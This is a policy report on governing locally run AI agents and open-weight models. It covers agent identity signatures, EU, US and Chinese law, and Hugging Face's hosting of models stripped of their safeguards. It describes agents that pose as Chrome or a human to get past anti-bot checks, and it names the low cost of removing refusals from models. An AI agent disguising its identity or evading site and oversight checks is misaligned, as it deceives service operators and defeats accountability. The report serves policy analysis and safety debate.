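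Visa (2025) launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 with Cloudflare's help. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that Visa vets each agent before giving it a signing key. The shop then checks the agent's signature against Visa's list of approved agents, according to Finextra's *The role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce*. Besides being admitted to the shop, the agent can check out faster by passing along a one-time card token.

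| Scheme | Who vouches for the agent | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | Nobody | The same key holder has come back |
| Cloudflare's Verified status | Cloudflare | The agent identifies itself honestly and has behaved well so far |
| Visa's protocol | Visa | Visa has approved the agent |

Visa's approval process includes security requirements. But neither a signature nor Verified status shows that an agent runs in a sandbox or asks its owner before spending money.

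### What an honest name costs today

At present, an agent often gets less access if it gives an honest name. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 with the same software under different names. They counted a refusal only when the site served a visitor calling itself Chrome at about the same moment. These are the percentages of sites that refused each name, with the home figures based on a smaller sample:

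| Name given | University network | Home connection |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Claude-User | 17.7 | 13.4 |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| GPTBot (collects training data for OpenAI) | 26.2 | 21.0 |

A fetcher with a famous name did worse than one with an unknown name, partly because sites treated it as a likely impostor. Chen and colleagues tried to retrieve 180 pages that sites had refused to their imitation of Anthropic's page fetcher, this time using the real one, which works from network addresses that Anthropic publishes. It retrieved 77% of the pages. Sites blocked only 2%, and the fetcher itself declined to retrieve 14%.

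Verification can therefore restore most of the lost access, at least for one large company that websites recognise by its network addresses. The experiment didn't test signatures, so a home user who signs requests may not regain as much access.

The home user also has an easier option, which is to give the program a browser's name. Of the sites that refused a program with an AI name, 61% on the university network and 69% on the home connection accepted the same program when it identified itself as Chrome. The disguise would work even better with a full browser, because about a tenth of sites refused simpler software under any name.

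Owners also can't easily find out a site's rules beforehand, so an owner who follows every published rule may still have their agent blocked. Of the refusals given to agents fetching pages for a user, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt didn't forbid those agents.

### Adoption is early

Few agents sign their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did. Amazon's AgentCore browser now signs its requests by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. Lumar, which checks whether websites are ready for agents, still calls the practice niche on the open web.

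More companies can check signatures than send them. Lumar lists Cloudflare, Akamai and Vercel among those that can check them, and Cloudflare alone serves more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most-visited sites, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Those sites could use the checks, but the figures don't measure how many do. Each site's owner decides which agents to admit, and there seems to be no published count of sites that let in signed agents they would otherwise refuse.

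Most website owners had done little to support agents of any kind by April 2026. webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026) reported on a scan of the 200,000 most-visited domains. About 4% of them stated how AI companies may use their content, and 3.9% offered pages in a simple text format that suits agents.

Interest is growing among bot operators. Laxman reported in *BotBase for Operators* in August 2026 that yearly applications to Cloudflare's directory had risen about sevenfold since 2023. But many of the hundreds of bots in the directory are search crawlers or monitoring tools rather than personal agents.

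### Can a self-hosted agent enrol?

In principle, someone who runs a local agent can register it with Cloudflare. The owner creates a key with OpenSSL, a free program, publishes the public half and submits its address through a form (Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*). Any Cloudflare customer can use the form, and software now makes the first checks. The owner mainly needs a domain name, which usually costs about $10 to $15 a year, and time to set everything up. Someone who can install a local model can probably manage this, but it is a lot of work for someone who just wants to order a charger.

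Cloudflare's approval also doesn't cover sites that use a different checker. Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth implementation* describes a separate registration that keeps the company's software from flagging the agent as malicious.

Enrollment would be easier if the orchestrator's developer enrolled once for everyone. In August 2025, Jin-Hee Lee's *The age of agents* announced that Cloudflare's first four "signed agents" included Goose, an open-source agent that Block designed to run locally. But a developer can't safely put one private key in every downloaded copy, because any user could extract it and sign requests as the developer. Each copy needs its own key, or its requests must pass through a server that signs them. Such a server would restore some outside control, but its operator would see which sites the agent visits.

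Cloudflare uses the term "intermediary" for a service that takes directions from many people, and warns that a website may trust the service's operator without trusting every user. It is experimenting with passing on information about the person behind each request, so that a site can block one abuser instead of the whole service.

The number of local agents would also strain a system that reviews them one by one. If 1% of the 175,000 Ollama hosts that SentinelLABS and Censys found had applied, Cloudflare would have received 1,750 applications, several times the "hundreds" of bots it lists.

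Visa's scheme is much harder to join. A developer who wants to handle real payments needs Visa's approval, several certifications and a place in its agent registry, according to Visa's developer documentation. A payments company can do that work, but a hobbyist would probably have to send purchases through an approved provider.

### What Let's Encrypt made cheap

Website encryption once had a similar problem. A site that uses HTTPS encrypts its traffic and needs a certificate showing that it controls its domain name. Owners usually had to pay for a certificate and install it by hand, and many who ran small sites didn't bother.

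Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. Its software checks that the applicant controls the domain, issues the certificate and can renew it automatically. Browsers meanwhile gave sites more reason to get one. From July 2018, Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted site "Not secure", which could frighten customers away.

When Let's Encrypt issued its billionth certificate in February 2020, it reported that 81% of page loads worldwide used HTTPS, up from 58% in June 2017. The two pressures overlapped, so these figures can't show how much each contributed.

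Chan and colleagues see Let's Encrypt as a model for agent identifiers. Free, open-source software could add an identifier to any local agent, and independent bodies could certify it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also suggests a system that, like Chrome's label, would give a warning when safeguards are missing. It would warn services and other agents against interacting with agents that lack certain safeguards.

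The HTTPS precedent suggests that many honest owners would probably enroll their agents if enrollment were free, took one command and renewed automatically, provided that sites rewarded them. But websites did not lose visitors by adopting HTTPS, whereas an agent that gives its real name may lose access to a fifth of popular sites. Free identifiers won't spread far until agents can use them without losing that access.

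The comparison is weaker for safeguards. Software can test control of a domain in seconds, but a sandbox is a setting on somebody else's computer, and the owner can switch it off a minute after passing the test.

Easy enrolment also helps people with bad intentions. A fraudster can get an HTTPS certificate for a fake bank, because the certificate confirms the domain and not the owner's honesty. Similarly, Meunier and Major accept that an agent's operator can abandon one identifier and create another. If a shop limited new identifiers to $50 of purchases until they built up a good record, a thief could still buy 100 domains at $10 each and get $5,000 of spending limits for $1,000. The shop would need other checks on payment, however good the signatures were.

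### Rewarding the safeguard itself

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests certificates that describe an agent, including which tools it can use, how much it may do without asking and how it handles private information. An auditor could confirm these details, and a service could then offer more to agents with better safeguards.

But certifiers may do their job badly. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Chan and colleagues therefore want someone to oversee the certifiers. Even an honest auditor would struggle to certify a local agent, because the owner controls the machine and can change the software after the audit.

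A service can avoid this problem by enforcing the safeguard itself. A bank could limit an agent to spending $100 a day and ask the account holder to approve anything above that on a phone. These limits would hold even if the owner had removed every check from the agent.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes a similar idea called "agent channels", which are separate entrances to a service for agents only. A shop's agent channel could offer a simpler interface and allow more requests per minute than its ordinary website. In return, the shop could require an identifier, make it easy to reverse mistaken orders and close the channel during an attack without locking out human customers. This looks like the most practical version of the idea for local agents, because the agent's owner benefits and the shop doesn't have to inspect the owner's computer.

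But the advantage may not last. In 2025, agents had trouble using websites built for people, so a simpler way in was attractive. Chan and colleagues warned that year that agents could soon learn to manage without one.

### Agents that pass as people

An agent can avoid all these requirements by posing as a person, and some products are built to do so. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 6 of the 30 agents identified themselves with a Chrome-like name and used home or local network addresses. The company BrowserUse advertised an agent that gets around anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

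Services could look for signs of automation in a visitor's behaviour. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded 720 visits to shopping pages by twelve people, six kinds of simple bot and three kinds of AI agent. Software analysing the visits correctly identified the type of visitor 95.8% of the time on average.

That is less reliable than it sounds. Suppose a shop has 1,000 visitors, of whom 50 are disguised agents, and the software makes mistakes equally often with agents and people. It would catch 48 of the agents but also wrongly flag 40 of the 950 people. The shop could ask everyone it flags for more proof, but it couldn't ban them all without banning those 40 people. The study was also small, and its agents may not have been trying to hide.

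Xu and Li point out another weakness of signatures, which is that an ordinary script can use an approved agent's key. They propose puzzles that a language model can solve and a simple program can't. Each puzzle asks a question about a long passage of text. Eight models answered 96.5% of the puzzles correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens per puzzle. The puzzles could keep junk traffic out of a channel meant for agents, but a model without safeguards would pass just as easily.

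For risky actions, a service could ask for proof of a person's identity, as banks do when someone opens an account. Chan and colleagues note that agents may be able to forge or steal identity documents, and that people would have to give up some privacy.

Some misuse involves no service that could refuse it. A local model can write a phishing message, malicious software or election disinformation without going online. The criminal still has to deliver it, but can do that by hand or with an ordinary script. The attackers who used ARTEX also acted without their victims' permission. Access rules give legitimate users a reason to keep safeguards and may deter some opportunists, but they do little to prevent these attacks.

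### What a cloud provider can notice

Many local agents run on rented machines, so Chan and colleagues also looked at cloud providers. A provider that notices a very large deployment and can tell it is running agents could ask the customer for proof that they keep logs or use identifiers. A customer who refused might have to buy hardware instead, which usually costs more at that scale.

The amount of computing a customer rents is a useful signal only for detecting large operations. At the $2 per processor-hour implied by Vonk's figures, a customer renting 1,000 processors would spend $48,000 a day and be easy to notice. A customer renting eight to run GLM-5.2 would spend $384 a day and look like thousands of others. An attacker could also split a larger deployment among several providers.

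The provider can't tell from usage alone what the customer is doing either. A thousand busy processors could be running agents, training a model or simulating the weather. The provider would have to question the customer or inspect the work, and inspection would expose the private data that many customers run their own models to protect.

Chan and colleagues presented this as a possibility, and there seems to be no published case of a cloud provider asking for such proof. The requirement would work much better for the rare customer who runs thousands of agents than for the small attacks that investigators have documented so far. Cloud providers couldn't apply it to agents run on home hardware.

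### Surveillance and the power of a few companies

People often choose local models for privacy, but identifiers could reduce it. A home user who signs every request with a personal web address gives every site the same label, so sites could track that person across the web by comparing records. If many users shared one label, each would be harder to track, but one abuser could get all of them blocked.

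*Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares agent identifiers to car licence plates, which most people can see but only some authorities can trace to a driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only after a crime or a serious dispute. This would hide the name from shops, but a careless intermediary could still leak it and a government could demand it. Some agents, such as one that helps a whistleblower, might need to stay anonymous.

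Control over access could also end up with very few companies. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. If these companies admitted only agents from a short list of approved developers, people would have to use those developers' products and accept their rules on data and content.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect agents controlled by big technology companies to watch their users more closely, steer them toward products the companies favour and make it hard for them to leave. They would prefer agents that answer only to the user and run on local hardware or an encrypted private cloud. A strict approval scheme could shut out these user-controlled agents along with dangerous ones.

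Critics already see signs of this in the signature system. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* describes signatures as the right basic tool but argues that the current version strengthens Cloudflare's hold on the market. It calls for checks that work the same way whichever company performs them.

Several proposals would spread the power more widely. Cloudflare has published an open format for lists of agents' keys, and a site can combine lists from several sources, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) goes further, letting anyone with a domain name issue identifiers that state what an agent is allowed to do. Rodriguez tested the scheme's search system with 10,000 simulated registrations, not on the open web. The scheme removes the central gatekeeper, but owners can vouch for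 their own agents, so a bank would still have to decide which issuers to trust.

Chan and colleagues also reply that services could ask for identifiers only where mistakes or misuse could do serious harm. They suggest starting with services such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and asking businesses before private individuals. They also suggest that courts or regulators could give credit to users who adopt safeguards voluntarily, instead of services turning everyone else away.

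Requiring checks only for risky actions would fit the evidence better than requiring them for everything an agent does. An offline model can explain a dangerous experiment, but someone who wants to carry it out may still have to order materials, and the supplier can check the buyer then. A bank has similar reasons to ask who is responsible for an agent before letting it transfer $10,000. A newspaper could let the same agent read an article without knowing who runs it.

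## What can laws and model-hosting sites require of local use?

A bank can set conditions only for agents that use its services, while a law can apply to the developer that publishes a model, anyone who alters it, the site that distributes it, and the businesses and private users who run it. But a legal duty achieves little if regulators can't find the person it applies to, and private users are much harder to find than developers.

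The European Union's AI Act sets out these duties in the most detail. An amendment in July 2026 postponed many of its rules for high-risk uses but rolled back nothing already in force, according to the information site euaiact.com's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. As of December 2026, the main duties are:

| Who | Main duties under the AI Act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Copyright policy, summary of training data and technical documents, with an exemption from the last for open-source models | None of these duties requires the model to refuse anything |
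| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | Also testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and security | The developer can't update or recall copies |
| Someone who modifies a model | Usually none | Removing refusals takes far too little computing to count |
| Site that hosts other people's models | Few, though other EU law covers illegal uploads | An altered text model is not usually illegal in itself |
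| Business that uses a model | Depends on the use | Inspectors may not know that a private copy exists |
| Private user | None for purely personal use | Only other laws, such as those against hacking, apply |

### Developers of open-weight models

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even from outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Z.ai therefore has duties under the Act if it offers GLM-5.3 in the EU.

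Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties depend largely on how much computing went into training the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains the two main thresholds. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk.

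A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. By that rule, training an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run at home, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 calculations. That is enough for the model to count as general-purpose, but it is only about one-fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold.

The developer of such a model can probably use the open-source exemption. To qualify, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the developer has to use a free and open licence, make no money from the model, and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. An exempt developer doesn't need to write the technical documents, but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

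Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption. Their developers have to test them for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks they find. When a model's weights are open, most of this work has to happen before release.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure is the limit, so a company with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million. On August 24, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

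The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can probably examine the few developers that train the strongest models, but not the thousands of people who alter them. The office may also learn about problems late. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had found out about the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

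### People who remove the safeguards

Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If nobody knows the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

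Removing refusals takes far less computation than either threshold. Vonk puts the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which would pay for 600 hours on a data-centre processor at $2 an hour. Even at the processor's full speed of roughly 10^15 calculations a second, that would be about 2 × 10^21 calculations. The higher threshold is about 1,500 times that number, and the lower one about 15 times.

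Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. He cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The computing test spares a hospital that adapts a model to its own records from having to meet the same requirements as an AI laboratory, but the amount of computing is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Regulators could instead ask whether someone has deliberately removed safeguards and published the result. They would still have to identify that person, who may be an anonymous hobbyist in another country.

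A company that sells an altered model is much easier to find. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto whose latest model is GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards. The company advertises it for offensive security work that other models refuse. A regulator or a court could order such a company to check its customers and keep logs.

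The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will put more pressure on sellers. It covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and lets individuals, but not companies, claim compensation for a defective product without proving negligence. A business that substantially modifies a product and sells it can count as the manufacturer. The directive excludes free software supplied outside a business, so it would probably not apply to a hobbyist who gives an altered model away.

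### Businesses and private users

A business's duties under the EU AI Act depend on what it does with the model. It has few duties if it uses a local agent to fix a payment page. Using the same model to rank job applicants is high-risk, and from December 2, 2027, the business will have to provide human oversight and keep logs. Running the model on its own hardware doesn't change these duties, but no AI provider will have records of what happened.

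National regulators will do much of this enforcement, and they have started slowly. 高 reported that only eight member states had told the Commission their main enforcement contact by March 2026.

Private users have no duties under the Act when they use AI for purely personal purposes, but criminal law still applies to them. Someone who writes ransomware at home for use in an attack is committing a crime, whether or not the model had safeguards.

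Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned selling, supplying or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the ban also affects providers of general-purpose AI, not only apps built to "undress" people in photographs. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover its prohibitions. Unlike the compute tests, the ban depends on what a system produces, so it can apply to a small altered model. The Act's exclusion for personal use may still protect private users from its penalties, which would leave those cases to national criminal law.

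### Rules in the United States and China

American rules on AI safety also focus on large developers. As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to report serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers open-weight models, but it places no duties on people who run a model. New York passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

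No federal statute seems to specifically restrict publishing weights, although the attack on Hugging Face intensified a debate in Washington about banning them, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2*. The government acted much more forcefully against a hosted service in its June order on Fable 5, but a similar order could not have removed every copy of GLM-5.2.

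China's 2023 interim measures regulate generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, not downloaded model files. Companies that provide these services are responsible for what the services produce and must act against users who break the law. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The measures exclude companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company can therefore face strict rules for its chatbot and much lighter ones for a private copy of the same model.

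### What Hugging Face allows

A site that distributes models could affect far more people than a regulator that pursues users one at a time. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", terms for models with their safeguards removed. That is about 0.2% of its three million models. Like the earlier counts of altered models, this one relies on labels.

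Hugging Face's content policy doesn't ban such models outright, but it restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to systems and content meant to generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Under the policy, the site can remove files and suspend accounts, and uploaders can complain by email or go to an outside dispute body. One clause, apparently written for Australian users, requires uploaders to reduce the risk that others will use their files to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

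The phrase "designed to" is open to dispute, because a model that answers everything can help a security tester, a novelist or a thief. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name identified it as a tool for offensive cyber work. The same uploader's other altered version stayed up. Its name didn't mention attacks, but the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders that were still up despite being openly marketed for attacks. One uploader claimed to have tested a model by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

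If the site enforces its rules mainly by reading labels, uploaders can avoid removal by renaming their models. GitHub, which hosts software, considers both how people configure an AI project and how they market it when judging whether it breaks the rules, according to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. Its rule covers sexual abuse material, violent extremism and intimate images made without consent, but not hacking. Hugging Face could go further and test popular altered models on requests for malicious code. Testing would be harder to evade than a word search, but it would also flag models that legitimate security testers use.

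People who distribute or study altered models disagree about their value. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that removes refusals, says most demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the method possible, wants developers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

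### A new owner

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors, agreed on September 3, 2026, to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Its chief executive promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that users wouldn't need Nvidia's hardware. Axios asked whether Nvidia would still steer developers toward its own products (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026).

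It is unclear how the deal will affect altered models, and there seems to be no evidence yet that it has changed what Hugging Face removes. Nvidia has more money for moderation and more to lose from a scandal or a dispute with a government. But it also sells the hardware people use to run open-weight models, and Huang had recently co-written an open letter supporting them. If Nvidia removed altered models too aggressively, some developers might move to another site.

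### What removal achieves once copies exist

Models removed from one site often reappear on another. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders some time before it removed the models, which also gave other people time to copy them.

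Removal could still deter opportunistic misusers if it makes a model harder to find. The petty scammer in the earlier example expects to make $20 and values an hour at $30, so the scam becomes unprofitable if the search takes more than 40 minutes. Taking down one copy won't add 40 minutes if the next result on the same site is just as good. It would work better to remove the most popular copies at the same time, without warning, and block identical files from being uploaded again. Uploaders can get around this block by changing the files slightly, so the site would also need to look for close matches.

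Large models may be easier to control this way than small ones, because a file of several hundred gigabytes is expensive to serve to thousands of people, so fewer sites will offer it for free. People can share an eight-gigabyte model almost anywhere. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering ready-made copies to everyone is a different matter.

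A site could also keep hosting the models but check who downloads them. It might ask for identification for the most capable altered models and leave small ones open. The check would take a security tester a few minutes and would force a scammer to reveal or fake an identity. One approved person could still share the file, and anonymous researchers would lose access to the restricted models.

### Credit for keeping safeguards

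Most of these rules punish wrongdoing, but a law can also treat people more leniently if they can show that they took sensible precautions. Chan and colleagues cite a US health-data law, 42 U.S.C. 17941, as a precedent for rewarding voluntary safeguards.

Under this law, the health department has to consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. If so, the department may reduce a fine, end an audit early or ask for less demanding remedies. The practices include published government standards, so an organisation knows in advance what will count. The department can't penalise an organisation more heavily for choosing not to adopt them.

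Texas has a similar provision for AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids a short list of intentional harms, such as building a system to encourage crime. A defendant can avoid liability if it finds its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while following a recognised framework such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. The law also protects a defendant when someone else misuses its system. This protection gives developers little reason to make safeguards hard to remove, because someone else would usually be the one misusing an altered copy.

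The EU offers a weaker kind of credit. When the Commission sets a fine for a developer of a general-purpose model, it must consider any commitments the developer made under the official code of practice.

Credit for keeping safeguards motivates a company only if a penalty is likely enough. Suppose that a company's agent leaks customer data once every two years even with its permission checks on. The fine is $100,000, or $50,000 if the company can prove that it kept the checks on. If the regulator hears about every leak, the credit saves an average of $25,000 a year, or $100 per working day. The 100-question check in the earlier example needs a credit of $15 a day to be worthwhile, so the company will keep it if the regulator hears about more than 15% of leaks. If the regulator hears about only 1%, the credit is worth $1 a day and the company will switch the check off.

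This approach suits health organisations because the law already requires them to report data breaches. A company that runs a local agent on customer records could face similar duties. Its insurer or business customers might also ask for proof of safeguards, which would give the credit value beyond the reduced fine.

A hobbyist running a model on a laptop expects no inspection or fine, so halving the penalty for users who keep safeguards on gives the hobbyist no reason to keep them. Opportunistic misusers also gain little, because no court would excuse deliberate fraud just because the fraudster had left a sandbox on.

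Compliance is also hard to prove on local hardware, because the owner can turn off a safeguard for months and then edit the log. A company could send a short digital fingerprint of each day's log to an outside service. The fingerprint would reveal later changes to the log without disclosing its contents, but it wouldn't prove that the original entries were complete. Regulators would probably have to combine such records with interviews and spot checks, as they do for other security practices.

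### The case for restricting release

A government could avoid many of these difficulties by stopping developers from publishing the most dangerous weights. Researchers and customers could still use those models through hosted services, under the kind of structured access Shevlane described.

The strongest reason to restrict publication is that it is permanent. A government can lift a restriction on a model that turns out to be harmless, and the public will have lost some months of use, but nobody can undo the release of a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. Restriction also puts the duty on a handful of companies that regulators can find, rather than relying on millions of users to keep a safeguard that brings them no benefit.

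This argument is strongest when a model is much more dangerous than anything already available, and weaker when a rival has published an equally good one, because an attacker can download that instead. Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests that restricting only one company, or one country's companies, would usually delay attackers' access to a comparable model by months.

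### The case against restricting release

Gomes argues that restrictions may move risky activity out of sight instead of reducing it. People who lose access to a published model may turn to foreign services, smuggled hardware or unofficial copies, which are harder to audit. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025, despite US export controls. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

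This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions fail overall. The smuggling figure doesn't show how many processors the controls kept from buyers. The survey covers public AI tools at work, where an employee needs only a browser to break the rule. To get a model that its developer never published, someone would have to steal it or make a costly effort to copy it.

His argument about who would lose from restrictions is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Governments and universities elsewhere often can't train a leading model, so open weights may be their only way to use one without sending data abroad or depending on a foreign company. Restricting open weights would reduce these users' control but not that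 of the countries that already lead.

Gomes also notes that hosted models can lose their safeguards when a provider lets customers train them further. But the provider can still check the customised version, as OpenAI does, and close the customer's account.

*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, from DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness makes technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how open models help defenders. It also accuses closed-model companies of lobbying against their competitors. Those companies do have a commercial interest in restriction, just as Nvidia and Hugging Face have one in openness. In Commey's release model, either side could be right, depending on how quickly attackers and defenders can find substitutes.

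Gomes would put controls in the hardware instead of restricting weights. Processors could prove to an outside party what they are running, and limit large jobs that lack such proof. An international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's would oversee the system. This could preserve some control over large-scale use while still letting people download models. But not all the gaming cards and data-centre processors already in use have these functions, and owners may object to hardware that reports on them. Small models on old laptops would remain outside the system for years.

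Governments could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to test models before publishing them and restricting only the models that would add substantially to the danger. Such a requirement might look like Wallace and colleagues' worst-case test of gpt-oss, which measured what the model could do after its developer deliberately trained it for misuse. The hardest decision would be where to set the limit, because a limit based on the models already public would rise whenever a laboratory in any country published a stronger one.
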